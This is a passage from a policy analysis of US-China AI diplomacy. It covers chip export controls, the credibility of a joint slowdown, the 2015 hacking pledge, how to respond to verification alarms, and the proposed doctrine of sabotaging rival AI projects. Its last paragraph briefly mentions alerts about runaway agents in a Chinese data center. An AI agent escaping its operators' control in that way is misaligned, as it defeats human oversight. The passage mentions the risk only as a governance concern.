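Other Chinese officials were more open to cooperation. The foreign ministry criticized "fear-mongering" but called for all parties to develop AI together, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Castillo and Chan note that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently urged faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defense conference in Beijing that week that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. *What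 Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) suggests that China's rejection reflects the state of US-China relations and may soften if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) praises the White House for the incident channel and again calls for coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

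### Whether chip controls help

The Commerce Department tightened those controls on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the new rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, and it took effect on the day of the meeting. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that remote access "has been curtailed" and reports him as saying that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under license.

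Supporters of the controls argue that they give Washington time and leverage. Some evidence suggests that they do give it time. The Business Times, a Singapore newspaper, reported in November that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas data centers. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and a company hoping for relief might exaggerate. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) urges Trump to reject any deal that weakens the controls, and doubts that guardrails without verification or enforcement would change Chinese behavior. But Harding also cites an estimate that Chinese AI will stop being short of compute in 24 to 36 months. If that estimate is right, the controls are steadily losing value as a bargaining tool.

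Opponents of US chip export controls argue that the controls remove Beijing's reason to agree. China gains little from a joint slowdown if Washington keeps widening the gap in chips, and the controls push Chinese companies to replace Nvidia, after which Washington would have less to offer. The controls also make it harder for Beijing to declare its existing chips, since doing so would mean admitting that some were smuggled.

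*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) accepts part of each argument. It assumes that China will refuse any slowdown that leaves it permanently second, and proposes using the threat of throttling China's AI to win a deal that slows both countries. Harding and Amodei, by contrast, want to keep the controls whatever happens. Controls that Washington will never lift may gain time, but Beijing has no reason to make concessions to get them lifted.

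Four kinds of evidence would help to settle the dispute:

- **Demand for relief.** Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for the H200, which suggests that permission to buy it is worth little to Beijing. But Chinese officials may be discouraging purchases or holding out for better chips. A private offer would be more informative, for instance a fixed number of licenses in return for a joint test.
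- **Speed.** Testers could run the same unpublished tests on Chinese models before and after November. If Moonshot's releases come as often as before and keep gaining on American ones, the new rule is buying little time.
- **Willingness to talk.** Three days after Washington tightened the controls, Xi asked for more coordination on AI risks. But neither government has shown that the dialogue due in November took place. A record covering several rounds of tightening and loosening would be more useful than one case.
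- **Chinese production.** If Huawei's output of usable chips rises quickly, the estimate of 24 to 36 months is about right, and Washington should trade its leverage soon or stop counting on it.

The evidence so far suggests that the controls slow Chinese companies without stopping Beijing from holding talks. It does not show that Beijing would accept a safety rule in exchange for lifting them.

### Who would keep the promise

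Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for a slowdown. The company had reported two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. A limit that froze companies' relative positions would benefit the leader. This is a reason to have someone other than the leading companies write the limit, though it doesn't make Amodei's warning false.

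No company wants to slow down alone. Fudan University describes an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause that would have applied only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify that the others had stopped. Leicht and Singer add that almost as much risk would remain if one major American developer refused to take part. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might also break competition law, and some people argue that the president could use that law against them. A government rule would solve both problems by binding every company, but the White House accord is voluntary.

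Beijing also has to consider who will govern in Washington. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so an agreement signed in 2027 might have less than two years before a new president could drop it. China saw this happen to the 2015 deal it joined, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. A year later Iran began to exceed them. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists Washington's shifting politics among the threats to the current détente, along with the chip rules and the unfinished tariff deal. Congress can also upset a deal, and in early December it was considering even stricter chip controls.

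An agreement can limit the damage from a change of government. The two sides could require six months' notice of withdrawal, with inspections continuing until the withdrawal takes effect. They could also arrange the exchange so that neither receives all its benefits before the other does. Congress could write the testing rule into law so that a new president could not repeal it alone.

The Chinese government can control its companies when it wants to. Regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group in November 2020, days before trading was due to begin, and fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the following April. A Chinese developer would therefore probably obey a safety rule that the leadership cared about.

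The greater difficulty is that nobody outside the Communist Party can make the leadership keep its word. Chinese courts answer to the Party, and no independent legislature or press could expose a secret military project. A 2017 law requires organizations to assist state intelligence work. The leadership itself may not know everything done in its name. In 2025 American prosecutors alleged that employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, sometimes broke into computers on their own initiative and tried to sell the data to state security offices. An agreement should therefore make each government responsible for everyone working on its territory, whether or not officials knew about the work.

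### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

The two countries have tried once before to restrain state-backed theft of technology. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking in order to help its companies compete. They also promised timely answers to requests for information about attacks, ministerial talks twice a year and a hotline for cases ordinary channels could not settle. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, such as the theft, revealed that summer, of files on more than 20 million people from the American government's personnel office.

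Hacking of companies did fall. The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. It counted about 60 active break-ins a month in early 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016.

The pledge cannot explain all of the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents made the pledge. American pressure may have started the decline. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies, and in the weeks before the 2015 summit it told reporters it was preparing sanctions. Xi was also reorganizing the armed forces and fighting corruption, which would have made it harder for military hackers to earn money on the side. FireEye could count only what it detected, so some of the decline may reflect better hiding, as work moved from easily detected military units to more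 careful groups under the Ministry of State Security.

The hacking never stopped completely. Within a month of the pledge, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into the networks of at least seven of its American customers, most of them technology companies. In November 2018 a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, said that China was violating the agreement. The following month, American prosecutors charged two men they accused of working with the Ministry of State Security to steal from more than 45 technology companies and government agencies. By then Washington and Beijing were in a trade war, and the ministerial talks had lapsed.

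The threat of sanctions probably restrained Beijing more than its promise did. It gave Beijing a specific loss to avoid, and private security companies were likely to expose violations. The threat became less effective when relations grew so bad that Beijing could expect penalties whether or not it complied.

The wording was also weak because a violation depended on what the thief intended and what the government knew. An American prosecutor could show that data had left a company, but it was much harder to show that Beijing had meant to help a Chinese competitor. The distillation charge has the same weakness. An AI standard would be easier to enforce if it defined violations by acts, such as publishing a model without a test certificate.

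### What to do about an alarm

Monitoring will sometimes suggest a violation when there isn't one. Suppose that a country violates the agreement in 5% of years, that monitoring catches 80% of those violations, and that it also raises a false alarm in 10% of clean years. Over a century, the other side would see 4 real alarms and 9.5 false ones. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ **30%**

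A government that punished its rival after every alarm would punish an innocent country seven times out of ten. If each side left the agreement at its first alarm, two countries that never cheated would have a 57% chance of ending it by mistake within four years.

The first response should therefore be to ask questions in private, which risks little and is easy to reverse. The United States and the Soviet Union had a standing commission for such questions under their 1972 arms agreements. In 1973 the Americans asked about new silos at Soviet missile bases that looked like forbidden launchers. Soviet officials explained that the silos were for launch-control crews, and the Americans eventually accepted this. The commission did much worse with a real violation. In 1983 the United States detected a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty limiting missile defenses. The Soviet government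 claimed for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989. Consultation needs a deadline so that a cheater can't use it to gain time.

Running a second check is far more useful than arguing longer about the first. If the second check is as accurate as the first and independent of it, a second alarm raises the chance of a violation to 77%, while a clear result lowers it to 9%. The checks are independent only if they can't fail for the same reason. After a suspicious satellite image, inspectors should look at power records or visit the site, because another satellite image might mislead them in the same way.

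The penalties can then rise with the evidence. The responses below are illustrative.

| Evidence | Chance of a violation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 30% | Private questions, with answers due in ten days |
| One alarm, then a clear second check | 9% | Close the case and record what caused the alarm |
| Two independent alarms | 77% | Suspend one benefit that is easy to restore, and ask for a visit |
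| Three independent alarms | 96% | Suspend the rule and publish the reasons |

Waiting for a second alarm cuts the share of violations that lead to a penalty from 80% to 64%. That is still enough to deter a cheater who would gain 10 if unpenalized and lose 30 if penalized, because any chance of a penalty above 25% is sufficient. If the cheater would lose only 5, the chance must exceed 67%, so 64% is slightly too low. A procedure that waits for a second alarm therefore needs a serious penalty.

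The 5% starting figure is also a matter of opinion. A senator who thinks China cheats in half of all years would, after a single alarm, see an 89% chance that it had cheated, and would regard ten days of questions as appeasement. The two governments should agree on the steps for handling an alarm before the first one, when neither knows which side it will concern.

### Reciprocity, rewards and sabotage

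Under *staged reciprocity*, each side takes a small step and continues only if the other matches it. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The lack of a treaty or inspections let both sides move quickly, but it also meant that American officials later could not confirm that Russia had finished its cuts.

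Dividing an agreement into small steps limits what a country can gain by cheating on any one of them, and the risk of losing the later steps gives it a reason to comply. Suppose an agreement has five steps, each worth 3 to a country if both sides comply, and cheating on a step brings an extra 2 unless the cheater is caught. A country caught on the first step loses that 2 and the other four steps, worth 12, so any chance of exposure above 2/14, or 14%, deters it. On the fourth step, only one later step worth 3 remains, and the required chance rises to 40%. On the last step, no later steps remain, so even a country certain to be caught would be no worse off than if it had complied. The two governments should therefore avoid setting a final step and renew the agreement regularly, so that a country caught cheating always loses future benefits.

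The steps also have to look equal to both sides. Washington might publish its hacking tests and expect China to delay an open-weight release in return, but Beijing might see the delay as a much bigger concession. Disputes like this could hold up the process for a year, which is a long time in AI.

*Withheld benefits* work faster, because one side can stop a reward as soon as it finds a violation. But the other side has to want the reward, and Beijing is wary of anything Washington could later take away. Harding cites reports from July that China's purchase of Boeing aircraft was falling apart because Beijing feared depending on American support. If the reward is chips, Washington also cannot take them back after delivery.

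Rented computing would be a better reward. An American company running a data center in Malaysia could cut off a Chinese customer the same day, and it would have records of how much computing the customer had used. The November rule already requires licenses for such large data centers, so Washington could grant licenses to Chinese developers that had passed the agreed tests. American hawks would object that the computing might help China's military, and Beijing might still prefer its own chips. China could also withhold its rare earths, which American industry depends on.

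The harshest approach needs no agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would start with spying and covert hacking, and could go as far as bombing data centers. The three call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the great powers' position. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments build large data centers far from cities and tell each other how they would escalate.

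The threat of sabotage might deter even a government that would accept any trade penalty because it expected cheating to bring permanent dominance. But the researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could tell when a rival's project was close to success, or do more than delay it. Analysts at RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage means striking first at something a rival is still building. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied that deterrence does not require perfect information, since even an uncertain threat makes a project riskier.

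That reply is reasonable for spying and perhaps for limited hacking, but much less so for bombing. With the alarm rates above, a government that attacked after a single alarm would hit an innocent project seven times out of ten. The threat would make verification harder, because a government that expected sabotage would hide its data centers instead of declaring them. It would also damage the incident channel. If Beijing knew that Washington planned to disguise sabotage as accidents, it could no longer believe an alert about runaway agents in a Chinese data center.
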